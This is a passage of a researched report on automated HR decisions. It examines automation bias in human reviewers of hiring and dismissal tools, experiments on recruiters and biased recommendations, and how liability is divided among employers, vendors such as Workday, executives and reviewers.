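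Foodinho had received a similar order in 2021. The authority also fined it that year, as Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* (2024) notes. According to GRC World Forums, the decision found that the company lacked adequate safeguards for the accuracy of riders' ratings and told it to check that accuracy. Foodinho challenged the decision in court, and in 2024 the authority concluded that it had made no significant changes since. The message sent to Galassi was still in use two years after his death. Foodinho had drafted replacements, but only in English, and had not introduced them.

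### How often this happens

These cases cannot show how often automated HR decisions go wrong, or how often employers stop checking them. Calculating a rate would require a denominator, such as the number of employers that use a certain kind of tool, and nobody chose these three companies at random. They became known through an applicant who applied twice, a blog post that spread widely, and a death that newspapers reported. Employers that found a bad rule early and quietly removed it would not appear among such cases, nor would employers whose bad rule is still in use.

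Some faults are also much more likely to be discovered than others. Suppose an employer's software applies an unlawful age limit, and each applicant it rejects has a 1% chance of reapplying with a different birth date. If the employer rejects 200 people, the chance that at least one of them discovers the rule is 1 − 0.99^200, or 87%. If it rejects only 20, the chance is 18%. Known cases will therefore tend to come from larger employers. They will also tend to involve blunt rules, because an applicant can expose an age limit by changing one field but could hardly detect a score that has slowly become less accurate.

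The investigation of Foodinho produced numbers for a whole company, but the 53,861 blocks are a count of actions, most of which may have been correct. The polls of managers leave the same gap. If the managers answered accurately, the ResumeTemplates.com poll suggests that layoffs without a case review are not rare at large US firms whose managers already use AI in staff decisions. It does not show how many of the layoffs were mistakes, or whether anyone at those firms had ever checked the tool's decisions more closely.

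## Do human reviewers catch the tool's mistakes?

Reviewers catch some of a tool's mistakes, but they approve others and add new ones by overruling correct recommendations. The net effect depends largely on whether the reviewer has information the tool lacks.

One reason reviewers approve mistakes is automation bias, the tendency to rely on machines too readily. Aviation researchers described it in the 1990s, when they studied how people used automated cockpit aids. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) explains its two forms. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning, as when a recruiter never opens a strong applicant's file because the score was low. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong recommendation. A manager would make this error if he dismissed the warehouse worker with the broken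 scanner because the software recommended it.

This sounds like carelessness, but a reviewer with limited time may have good reason not to check a tool that is usually right.

### When checking is worth the effort

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua's 2022 working paper on recruiters, models this choice. Each applicant is either good or bad, and the tool gives each one a score s between 0 and 1. The scores have density a·s^(a−1) for good applicants and a·(1−s)^(a−1) for bad ones, where a is the tool's precision. If a is 1, both kinds of applicant get every score equally often, so the scores are useless. As a rises, good applicants' scores cluster near 1 and bad applicants' scores near 0.

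The reviewer sees the score and works out the probability P that the applicant is good. If half of all applicants are good, Bayes' rule gives

P = s^(a−1) / (s^(a−1) + (1−s)^(a−1)).

A right decision is worth 1 to the reviewer. Checking always reveals the right answer but subtracts C, so a reviewer who checks ends up with 1 − C. If one of the two possible answers is right with probability P, a reviewer who doesn't check picks the likelier answer and is right with probability P or 1 − P, whichever is larger. Checking is therefore worthwhile only when P lies between C and 1 − C.

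Suppose C is 0.2. If a is 2, the formula reduces to P = s, and the scores of all applicants combined are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The reviewer checks every score from 0.2 to 0.8, or 60% of cases. In the other 40%, the likelier answer is wrong 10% of the time on average, so 4% of all decisions are wrong. The tool alone, with a cut-off at 0.5, would be wrong in 25% of cases.

Now take a worse tool, with a at 1.5. On its own it would err in 35% of cases. Its scores leave more doubt, so the reviewer skips only those below about 0.06 or above about 0.94 and checks 90% of cases. Just 1.4% of decisions end up wrong. The worse tool leads to fewer wrong decisions because the reviewer relies on it less. With much better tools, the errors fall again:

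| Precision (a) | Errors by the tool alone | Cases the reviewer checks | Decisions that end wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 35% | 90% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 25% | 60% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 13% | 26% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 3% | 6% | 1.2% |

On these assumptions, a tool would have to err on its own in fewer than about 4% of cases to lead to better decisions than the tool that errs in 35%. Dell'Acqua also shows that a reviewer who underestimates the tool makes more accurate decisions, because she checks more often.

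Both results depend on perfect checks. Suppose a check reduces the reviewer's payoff by only 0.1 but gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. The expected payoff from checking is still 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the reviewer checks the same cases. But 10.4% of decisions are now wrong with the worse tool and 10.0% with the better one, so the worse tool no longer leads to better decisions. Dell’Acqua acknowledges that perfect checks are a simplification and expects the tension to remain without them. People will probably still check a better tool less, but whether this makes the final decisions worse depends on how accurate their checks are.

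The comparison also leaves out the reviewer's effort. In the original example, errors and effort together cost 0.19 per case with the worse tool and 0.16 with the better one. An employer that valued reviewers' time as the example does would still choose the better tool.

### The experiment with 181 recruiters

Dell'Acqua tested the model on 181 freelance recruiters, hired at their usual rates, which averaged about $40 an hour. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to interview. He could check their decisions against a right answer, which most hiring studies lack, because he built the applications from an OECD survey that had tested people's maths skills, and he told the recruiters to judge maths ability alone. The more accurate recruiters earned a bonus of up to $20.

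Dell’Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to four groups. One group worked without a tool. The other three got recommendations that were right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always, depending on the group, and the instructions stated the tool's accuracy. The recruiters practised on the first 12 applications, with feedback after each, and the main results come from the other 32. He left out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

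Recruiters' effort and how often they followed the tool both fit the model. Recruiters without a tool spent about 20 seconds on each application. Those with the weaker tool spent 9 or 10 seconds more, and those with the better tool spent slightly less time than those with none. Recruiters followed the weaker tool in about 53% of cases and the better tool in about 74%.

There is less evidence that the extra work led to better decisions. Without a tool, recruiters made the right decision on 72.3% of applications. The better tool added about 2 percentage points and the weaker tool about 3, but a difference that small between the tools could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). The weaker tool's advantage was borderline significant only on a measure that also counted recruiters' confidence in each decision. On this scale of 1 to 10, they averaged about 7.4 with the weaker tool and 7.2 with the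 better one (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the statistical controls).

The benefit of the weaker tool came almost entirely from recruiters who reported considerable HR experience. They were more inclined to trust their own judgment, so they made more mistakes than inexperienced recruiters when using the tool that was always right.

The experiment shows how recruiters respond to a tool they have just started using. Accuracy hardly changed between the first and second halves of the 32 applications, but the session lasted only about an hour, so it cannot show whether recruiters check less after several months of approving recommendations.

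### Would it be better to remove the reviewer?

Jason Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, sees a much larger gap in the same results. On his reading, recruiters using the better tool were right 74.4% of the time, while the tool alone was right 85% of the time. Recruiters using the weaker tool were right 75.4% of the time, about as often as that tool alone. He concludes that employers should remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one.

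The published numbers give a rough idea of what went wrong. Recruiters departed from the better tool's recommendation in about 26 of every 100 cases. To end up at 74.4% accuracy, they must have replaced a right answer with a wrong one about 18 times and corrected a mistake about 8 times. The tool made 15 mistakes per 100, so they caught about half. (The same sum for the weaker tool implies that recruiters caught about 95% of its mistakes, which is hard to believe of people who got 28% of applications wrong on their own. Both estimates should be treated with caution.)

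Collins also doubts that the difference between the two tools would replicate. The instructions said that the better tool had performed "very well" and the weaker one "well", so recruiters may have reacted to the wording rather than the percentages. Recruiters with the better tool were slightly more accurate than those without one. The results therefore do not support the claim, which Collins quotes from Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than recruiters with no AI.

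Collins's advice makes sense for an employer whose situation matches this experiment. With 12,000 applications a year, a tool that is right 85% of the time would make 1,800 mistakes, and recruiters who lowered its accuracy to 74.4% would raise that to about 3,070. Removing the recruiters from the process would prevent about 1,270 wrong decisions and save their time. Recruiters may also overlook good applicants whom a tool would find. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, a field experiment on recorded interviews, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) found signs that AI assessment captures soft skills and potential that people miss. The recruiters' assessments also showed several cognitive biases that the AI's did not.

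But an employer rarely knows that its tool is right 85% of the time. Dell'Acqua could measure accuracy because he had maths scores even for the people the recruiters turned down. An ordinary employer has no such scores for the people it rejects, and its estimate from a trial may be out of date. Removing the reviewers also removes some of the people who might notice that the tool's results have changed.

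The reviewer may also be able to find facts that are missing from the tool's data. Suppose software recommends 100 dismissals, of which 15 are wrong, and 10 of those errors occur because the data omits something, such as a broken scanner or unrecorded sick leave. A reviewer could catch all 10 by phoning each worker's supervisor. If she only rereads the productivity log, she is in much the same position as Dell'Acqua's recruiters and could easily make the results worse. The employer should keep a reviewer who makes those calls, and could reasonably ask her to overrule the software only when she has learned something missing from its data.

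An employer might try to keep only its best reviewers. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), which discusses bank loans, notes that a small subset of decision-makers can recognise cases where a model has too little data, and make more accurate and fairer decisions than the model. But nobody has worked out how to identify them in advance. The paper also warns that a lender may overrule a favourable prediction and refuse the loan, so human review can hurt applicants as well as help them.

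Overall accuracy can also hide unfairness. If a tool is right for 90% of applicants from a group that makes up four fifths of the pool, but only 65% of everyone else, it is still right 85% of the time overall. Removing the reviewers would leave this inequality in place, but it is harder to say what a reviewer should do about it. The EU AI Act requires human oversight to protect fundamental rights as well as accuracy, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that a reviewer of hiring decisions would have to apply non-discrimination law rather than the vendor's statistical definition of fairness. Courts have interpreted that law largely by context, so there may be no agreed right answer. Without one, it is difficult to show that automation bias caused a reviewer's mistake.

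### When the tool prefers one race

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether people correct a tool that favours applicants of one race. Their 528 participants were US adults recruited online, not professional recruiters. In each scenario, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three applicants to interview. Four of the applicants were about equally qualified, two of them white and two from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). The fifth was clearly unqualified.

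Each participant first chose without recommendations. The next three scenarios came in random order, one with balanced recommendations, one with moderately biased recommendations and one with severely biased recommendations. The researchers simulated the recommendations, basing the moderate bias on the preferences of three real language models. Aylin Caliskan, the senior author, explains in HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* that real hiring data is almost impossible to get.

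Participants had to choose three people, so anyone who passed over the unqualified applicant had to choose more people from one group than the other. Without recommendations, or with balanced ones, they favoured white applicants about as often as the other group. The severely biased tool recommended both applicants from one group and neither from the other. For high-status jobs, such as construction manager, participants favoured white applicants about 90% of the time when this tool recommended them, and the other group about 91% of the time when it recommended that group. With moderate bias, participants' preferences did not differ significantly from the tool's recommendations.

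Participants who considered the tool's recommendations poor were still influenced by them. When a severely biased tool recommended against white applicants for high-status jobs, these participants were 44.6% less likely to favour those applicants than when they had no recommendations.

This does not mean that participants missed 90% of the tool's mistakes. The applicants were equally qualified, so no single choice was wrong, and a person with four minutes might reasonably let the tool break a tie. Each participant also saw severe bias only once, so they had little chance to notice a pattern. Reviewers at an employer may have the same difficulty if they each see only a few of the tool's decisions.

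Inattention was a separate problem. In 15% of trials, participants chose the unqualified applicant, even though the résumé was for a different occupation and the tool never recommended that person. Wilson and colleagues excluded those trials, so their main results describe people who were paying at least some attention.

They also tested an intervention by having some participants take an implicit association test before choosing applicants and others take it afterwards. The test measures how quickly people sort words and pictures, which indicates how strongly they associate, for example, white people with high status. Some employers use similar tests in training on unconscious bias. Taking the test first seemed to make people up to 13% more likely to choose applicants who didn't fit the racial stereotype of the job. HCAMag reports this as a 13% drop in bias, but the evidence is weaker than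 that suggests. The order of the tasks had a statistically significant effect on how choices differed between high-status and low-status jobs, but none of the direct comparisons between conditions was significant. Participants' test scores also didn't help predict whom they chose.

HR and banking professionals also failed to prevent discrimination in a larger experiment. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked about 1,400 of them in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions. Some received recommendations from a discriminatory AI and others from one designed to be fair. The professionals followed the recommendations in 55% of cases, whichever AI they came from. According to EU Policy Lab (2024), a European Commission team, the participants largely ignored the advice and followed their own prejudices, for example that people of some nationalities are more reliable. Automation bias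 was therefore probably not the main problem. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. Reviewers with such prejudices could introduce discrimination by overriding fair recommendations, as well as approve unfair ones.

### Recruiters who could search for themselves

The most encouraging evidence comes from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Its recruiters search a database of over 180,000 CVs and typically contact about 20 people for each vacancy. Since 2023, an algorithm has first given them a list of 100 recommended people. They can go through the list and then search for others, or skip it and search on their own. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies that recruiters handled between April 2023 and July 2025. Kaya works for Jobindex.

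The researchers calculated impact ratios for women, treating everyone in the database as an applicant. If recruiters had simply contacted the people at the top of the algorithm's list, the ratio would have been 0.70. Recruiters who skipped the list achieved 0.81, and those who used it achieved 0.85. Among the people contacted by recruiters who used the list, the ratio was 0.79 for those from the list and 0.88 for those the recruiters later found in their own searches. Reviewing the list therefore corrected part of the imbalance, and the recruiters' own searches corrected more of it.

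The ratio also rose as recruiters looked more closely. When they used the list, it was 0.73 for people who appeared on their screens, 0.78 for those whose CVs they opened and 0.85 for those they contacted. Kaya and Bogers think closer scrutiny produced fairer choices. But Jobindex hides names, photos and gender from its recruiters, so it is unclear how they could have corrected the imbalance on purpose. The ratio compares everyone in the database, not only the people qualified for a given vacancy, so a value below 1 does not prove discrimination.

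Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and the algorithm do better together than either does alone. Their study is good evidence that the recruiters chose more equally than the algorithm, but weak evidence that the algorithm helped them. Recruiters decided for each vacancy whether to use the algorithm's list, partly based on the industry and how difficult the vacancy looked. They may have used it more for jobs that suited more of the women in the database, as the algorithm's own lists suggest. The ratio for those lists was 0.71 for vacancies where recruiters used them and 0.70 for all vacancies, which implies roughly 0.68 where recruiters didn't. Recruiters had no influence on that gap of 0.03, which is nearly as large as the gap of 0.04 between recruiters who used the list and those who didn't.

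Jobindex's recruiters could look for people the algorithm had left out, which was an important advantage over the participants in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues. A reviewer who can only accept or reject what is on the screen cannot do this.

### Can a reviewer make a bad tool look acceptable?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green argues that, beyond the mistakes reviewers miss, oversight rules can do harm by legitimising flawed tools. For example, a government agency may want to use an algorithm that critics consider inaccurate or unfair, and lawmakers may allow it on condition that a person reviews each decision. The condition reassures people, but the evidence suggests that reviewers are mostly unable to do what it requires. The agency then uses a tool that it might otherwise have had to fix or give up.

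Green wants institutions to oversee algorithms instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision and show evidence that its proposed form of human review works. The public would then have a say in whether the agency may go ahead.

He wrote about governments, but an employer can use a reviewer in the same way. Foodinho, for example, defended its deactivation of riders' accounts by saying that people had made the decisions. An HR department could similarly answer a complaint about its screening tool by pointing to the recruiter who clicked "reject", even if the recruiter spent three seconds on the file.

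Green and Collins both think that people are poor at correcting algorithms, but Collins would remove the person, while Green would ask whether the agency should be using the algorithm. Which response is better depends partly on how accurate the tool is on its own. Collins has the better case for a task like Dell'Acqua's, where the tool was right 85% of the time and recruiters were right 72% of the time. But if a tool of unknown accuracy recommends dismissals, removing the reviewer would leave nobody to notice a fault like the broken scanner, so Green's question should come first.

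Reviewers do sometimes catch mistakes. Green discusses an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of a risk-scoring tool's errors. An article in The Parliament Magazine also mentions child-welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's wrong advice. It places them in the UK but may be describing the Allegheny case, so it probably isn't a second example. The article also reports an experiment in which people failed to learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. It calls for the EU to require tests of human oversight, which is close to what Green proposes.

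Reviewers can also be useful even if they rarely notice mistakes themselves. Ibrahim Diallo's managers already knew his dismissal was a mistake and needed someone who could cancel it. His case is a good reason to have a reviewer who can hear objections and reverse decisions, but it does not show that the reviewer will find errors nobody has complained about.

The recruiters at Jobindex behaved very differently from the participants in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, and an employer can't tell from a job title which group its own reviewers resemble. It can find out by mixing test cases with planted mistakes into their work and counting how many of the mistakes they catch.

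## Who is responsible: the vendor, the employer, the executive or the reviewer?

In the United States, the employer is liable to the applicant or worker for a discriminatory HR decision, even if a vendor's software made it. The vendor may be liable as well, but the leading case on that question has not gone to trial. Executives can be liable to their own company for ignoring serious problems, though shareholders rarely win such cases. Applicants seldom have grounds to sue the reviewer, but the reviewer may still be blamed inside the company.

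### The employer

Three federal statutes cover most claims. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA) protects people aged 40 and over, and the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) protects disabled people. Legal 500 notes that Title VII and the ADA apply to employers with at least 15 employees and the ADEA to those with at least 20, while some state laws cover smaller employers.

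An employer can violate these statutes through disparate treatment or disparate impact. Disparate treatment means intentionally treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. If iTutorGroup programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or older, as the EEOC alleged, that was disparate treatment. Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but excludes one group more than another without sufficient justification. It requires no intent, so an employer whose tool recommends 60% of men and 45% of women could face such a claim even if nobody there knew about the gap.

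A disparate-impact case under Title VII has up to three steps. The applicant first has to identify a practice and show that it caused a significant gap between groups. The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that would serve the employer's purpose but that the employer refused to adopt.

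An employer that stopped checking its tool may struggle at the second step, where it must show that a screening score is job-related. It needs evidence that people with higher scores do the job better, and if it has never compared scores with later performance, it may have only the vendor's study. The defence is easier in age cases, where the employer only has to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

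None of these steps depends on who wrote the software. A National Law Review article on AI beyond hiring notes that no federal statute excuses an employer because a vendor, rather than a manager, made or influenced the decision. Another National Law Review article explains that an employer keeps its own disability obligations even if a vendor promises that its test is "ADA-compliant". If an applicant with a hand tremor does badly in a timed game, for example, the employer may have to offer her another way to show her skills. Connecticut goes further. According to Legal 500, employers there have been unable since October 2026 to defend themselves against a discrimination claim by saying that they relied on an AI tool.

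Applicants who sue an employer over AI don't always win. *Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI* (Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy, 2026) discusses two recent decisions in which employers defeated discrimination claims without the court deciding whether they had used AI.

### What the federal retreat changed

In 2025 the EEOC removed its AI guidance, which covered how to assess whether software and algorithms have an adverse impact under Title VII. On April 23 of that year, President Trump signed an executive order directing the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact theory when they enforce civil rights laws, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports.

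Neither step changed the statutes. Guidance is only an agency's reading of the law. An executive order can direct federal agencies on which cases to bring, but it can't repeal a right to sue that Congress created. Applicants can therefore still bring disparate-impact claims themselves. On *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast from the law firm Duane Morris, Jerry Maatman cites the case against Workday as an example of private lawyers using the theory after the order.

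The EEOC also had few AI cases to drop. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that the agency had not started any cases of its own over an employer's use of AI, even before the order. The firm presumably does not count the iTutorGroup case, since that software may not have used AI. The agency had filed a brief supporting Derek Mobley, the applicant suing Workday.

The main loss for applicants is probably the EEOC's help in getting evidence. The EEOC can demand an employer's records when it investigates a complaint, while a rejected applicant has only her rejection letter. Employers have the same duty under federal law as in 2024, but a tool that unintentionally disadvantages a group is now less likely to be discovered.

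New Jersey moved in the opposite direction in December 2025, when its Division on Civil Rights finalised rules on disparate impact that expressly cover automated tools. According to a Mondaq article on the rules, an employer whose practice has a disparate impact must show that the practice is necessary to achieve a "substantial, legitimate, nondiscriminatory interest". The applicant can then respond with a less discriminatory alternative, which need not be equally effective for the employer.

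Suppose a tool rejects everyone who scores below 0.7. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 would nearly close a gap between two groups but give recruiters 400 more files to read, which is 20 hours of work at three minutes a file. Under New Jersey's rules, the employer could not refuse the lower threshold merely because of those extra hours.

The rules also require employers to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a vendor's product complies with state law, but taking those steps is not a complete defence if the tool discriminates. An employer that vets a tool before buying it and never checks it again could therefore still be held liable. The Mondaq article lists failing to monitor tools continuously among employers' likely mistakes, but this is the lawyers' advice and they do not attribute it to a specific rule.

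### Can the vendor be liable too?

In February 2023, Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers that had rejected him. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) sets out his allegations. Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's platform, and that he met the requirements but was rejected every time. One of the jobs was at Hewlett Packard, where he was already doing similar work as a contractor. He applied for another, at the insurer Unum, at 12:55 one morning and was rejected at 1:50.

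Software could infer Mobley's race and age from his résumé, which showed that he graduated in 1995 from Morehouse, a historically Black men's college. He alleges that Workday's tools learned from biased data and that some employers also used Workday-branded personality tests, on which people with depression are likely to do worse.

Workday replied that it only sells software, so the discrimination laws don't apply to it. Mobley argued that they do because Workday could be an employment agency, an agent of the employers, or an "indirect employer" that interferes with people's access to jobs elsewhere. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of his complaint in January 2024 because it did not support any of these theories. He added more detail, and in July 2024 she accepted the agent theory.

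The federal statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Lin held that a vendor can be an agent if employers have delegated to it a function they traditionally perform themselves, such as rejecting applicants, whether the vendor uses software or people to do it. She contrasted Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet program, which would have no part in choosing whom to reject even if an employer used the program to sort applicants by birth date and remove everyone over 40. If Mobley is right, Workday does take part, because its tools recommend some candidates and reject others.

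Lin also gave an example of what could happen without the agent theory. Suppose a vendor secretly designs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges, and the employers that buy it have no idea. Workday's lawyer acknowledged that an employer would have to know about the filter before anyone could sue it for intentional discrimination. If the vendor were also exempt, nobody would be liable for a deliberate act of discrimination. (The employers could still face a disparate-impact claim.)

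She rejected the employment-agency theory. An employment agency finds workers for employers or jobs for workers, and Mobley had found the vacancies himself before he dealt with Workday. Because she accepted the agent theory, she did not need to decide whether Workday was an indirect employer. She also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, since even if Workday knew its tools had unequal effects, that would not show it intended them. Mobley may ask to revive those claims if he finds evidence of intent.

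### What the court has not decided

These were rulings on pleadings. When a defendant asks a court to dismiss a complaint, the judge assumes its facts are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, calls such a motion a legal "So what?" Lin has therefore held that Workday could be liable if its software did what Mobley says, but she has not found that it did.

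Lin found it plausible that software had made the 1:50 a.m. rejection, which was enough at that stage. At a trial, Mobley would have to show which software rejected him and on what basis. An employer's own kill question could also produce a rejection within an hour. In that case, Workday would look more like the spreadsheet company.

On May 16, 2025, Lin preliminarily certified a collective action over age discrimination, in the ruling that attracted the most attention. Holland & Knight (2025) describes the collective as applicants aged 40 and over whom Workday's platform had denied employment recommendations. Applicants have to opt in to the case, and preliminary certification allows the plaintiff's lawyers to notify them. To obtain it, Mobley only had to plausibly show that a common policy had affected all of them.

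Workday objected to including applicants who had gone through HiredScore, a product it acquired later and said used different algorithms. In July 2025, Lin included them anyway and left those objections for a later stage, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

Lin issued two more rulings on the pleadings in 2026. In March, Lin held that job applicants, as well as employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the ADEA. Two federal appeals courts have held the opposite, according to HR Dive (2026), so an applicant's chances may depend on where she sues. Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026) reports that in June, Lin allowed claims under California's discrimination law to proceed for applicants and jobs outside the state. ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* presented the June ruling as approval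 for a class action, but Lin had not certified a class.

The applicants asked her to do that in September 2026, for claims of race, sex, age and disability discrimination. They argued that the case was too expensive and complex to bring individually, according to Hoff's *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class* (2026). On November 10, Workday opposed the request and also asked Lin to undo the age collective. She plans a hearing on the class in March 2027. If she undoes the collective on the terms Workday wants, its members can still sue individually, Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) reports.

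More than 15,000 people have joined the collective. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) puts the number of potential members in the millions. If it is two million, fewer than 1% have opted in. Many applicants may not know that software assessed them, which experts give as a possible reason for the small number of lawsuits over AI hiring tools, according to Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi*, a translated Reuters report.

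The main dispute now is over who made the decisions. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes the company's description of itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday says that each customer configures the software differently, that employers choose whom to hire, and that there is no proof its tools evaluated most of the applications. One of the three features in the case compares skills in a résumé with those in the job advertisement, and Workday says most customers never used it.

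If recruiters read the files and decided for themselves, Workday has a good defence, because nobody delegated the decision to it. If they seldom opened the files the software ranked low, the agent theory becomes much stronger. Workday's liability may therefore depend on how its customers worked, which the court has not yet examined at trial. Workday's argument also leaves those customers responsible for the settings they chose and the rejections that followed.

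A vendor can also face claims over how it gathers and uses information about applicants. HR Dive describes a California lawsuit alleging that Eightfold AI compiled reports on applicants without their knowledge or consent and ranked them by their "likelihood of success". Such a claim could succeed even if the rankings treated every group equally.

### What an indemnity clause can shift

An employer that loses a discrimination case may want the vendor to pay under an indemnity clause, a contract term in which one party promises to cover some of the other's losses. Clauses that would cover the total cost of such a suit are rare, according to the National Law Review article on AI beyond hiring.

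Suppose an employer owes $2 million in damages and $500,000 to its lawyers, and its contract caps the vendor's indemnity at one year's fees, or $300,000. The employer still pays $2.2 million. It may pay all $2.5 million if the clause excludes losses caused by the customer's settings and the employer chose the threshold. A small vendor with many customers could also go bankrupt before it paid any of them.

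Courts may not fully enforce even a generous indemnity clause. In *Equal Rights Center v. Niles Bolton Associates* (2010), a federal appeals court refused to let a property developer shift all its liability under housing and disability law to its architect, because a developer that could do so would have less reason to obey the law itself. The same reasoning could apply to an employer that expects its vendor to pay for every violation, though the case was not about hiring and another court might treat an employer differently.

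Even if the vendor pays every dollar, the employer keeps its own duty. The applicant never signed the contract and can still sue the employer, and a court can order the employer to change how it hires. The indemnity also does nothing for other applicants whom the tool wrongly rejected and who never sued. (In the EU, the AI Act gives vendors and employers separate duties.)

Other contract terms can do more to prevent mistakes. The National Law Review article on vendors' assurances says that employers need access to validation studies, analyses of adverse impact and audit documents. An employer could also require notice before each software update and the right to export every recommendation with the software version that produced it. Without such terms, an employer may lack the data it needs to meet its duty to check the tool.

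### Executives and directors

Applicants can rarely hold an executive personally liable under Title VII or the ADEA. In *Miller v. Maxwell's International* (1993), the federal appeals court for the western states held that individual supervisors are not liable under either statute. As Lin recounts in her 2024 order, the court reasoned that Congress had exempted small employers to spare them the cost, so it could hardly have meant to make individual employees liable. The court also expected an employer that had paid damages to correct the responsible employee's conduct.

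Executives and directors owe duties to the company. Delaware law defines those duties for most of the largest US companies because they are incorporated there. Delaware's Court of Chancery described a duty of oversight in *In re Caremark* (1996), and the state's Supreme Court set out the limits of that duty in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors breach it if they make no effort to set up a system for reporting problems, or if they have one and consciously ignore the problems reported through it.

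In both situations they must have acted in bad faith, meaning they knew they were failing to do their job. Even gross carelessness is not enough. The judge in *Caremark* called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law". Shareholders usually bring it on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company, not to a rejected applicant.

In January 2023, the Court of Chancery ruled in a case against McDonald's executives that officers owe this duty too. The ruling concerned David Fairhurst, who ran the company's HR department as global chief people officer from 2015 to 2019. Shareholders alleged that he had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment, including complaints to the EEOC and a strike by restaurant workers, and that he had harassed employees himself. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster held that an officer's duty generally covers the part of the business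 the officer runs. Officers must make a good-faith effort to gather information about that part and either deal with serious problems or report them to their superiors.

Laster initially allowed the claim against Fairhurst to proceed. Fairhurst's own alleged misconduct made it easier to infer that he had ignored the warnings on purpose. Few cases about software would support that inference.

The case ended within weeks, without a trial. On March 1, 2023, Laster dismissed the claims against the directors because they had responded to the warnings, for example with new policies and training. Since the directors faced no serious threat of liability, they could decide impartially whether McDonald's should sue Fairhurst. The shareholders had not asked the directors to sue, so the shareholders could not pursue the claim against him on the company's behalf. No court found that Fairhurst had breached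 his duty of oversight, but Laster's ruling that officers owe this duty still stands. In *Segway v. Cai*, decided that December, another judge of the same court dismissed an oversight claim against a former company president and confirmed that officers, like directors, are liable on such claims only if they acted in bad faith.

No court appears to have applied the oversight duty to an HR tool. The reasoning in the McDonald's case could extend to one, since hiring and dismissals fall within a chief people officer's area. If she approves a screening tool and forgets to assign anyone to check it, she is careless, and the company may lose a discrimination case over it, but she has probably not acted in bad faith. Shareholders would have a much stronger claim if her analysts had reported to her three times that the tool was rejecting older applicants at twice the rate of younger ones, and she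 had told them to stop measuring.

This gives executives an incentive not to ask for reports, because they then have fewer warnings to ignore. Delaware law limits the incentive by treating a complete failure to set up reporting as a possible breach in itself. But the best-known successes for plaintiffs involve risks central to the company's business. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a claim go ahead against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose board allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety before a listeria outbreak that killed three people. A hiring tool is seldom that central to a company's business, although it might be at a staffing agency.

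### The reviewer

*Miller* protects reviewers from personal liability under Title VII and the ADEA in the same way. Under the UK's Equality Act 2010, however, an employee who discriminates at work can be liable along with her employer. She has a defence if her employer told her that her actions were lawful and it was reasonable for her to believe this. A recruiter might rely on that defence if the legal department had assured her in writing that the tool was safe to use.

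A reviewer can also get the blame without being liable. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares people in this position to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the organisations behind it.

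One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had little practice doing. They made serious mistakes, and much of the public discussion focused on those. Elish argues that the automation helped cause the mistakes by leaving the pilots out of practice and then returning control to them at the most difficult moment.

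Foodinho's explanation for the message it sent Sebastian Galassi fits the idea closely. The company blamed human error, although the operator had no control over what the system sent.

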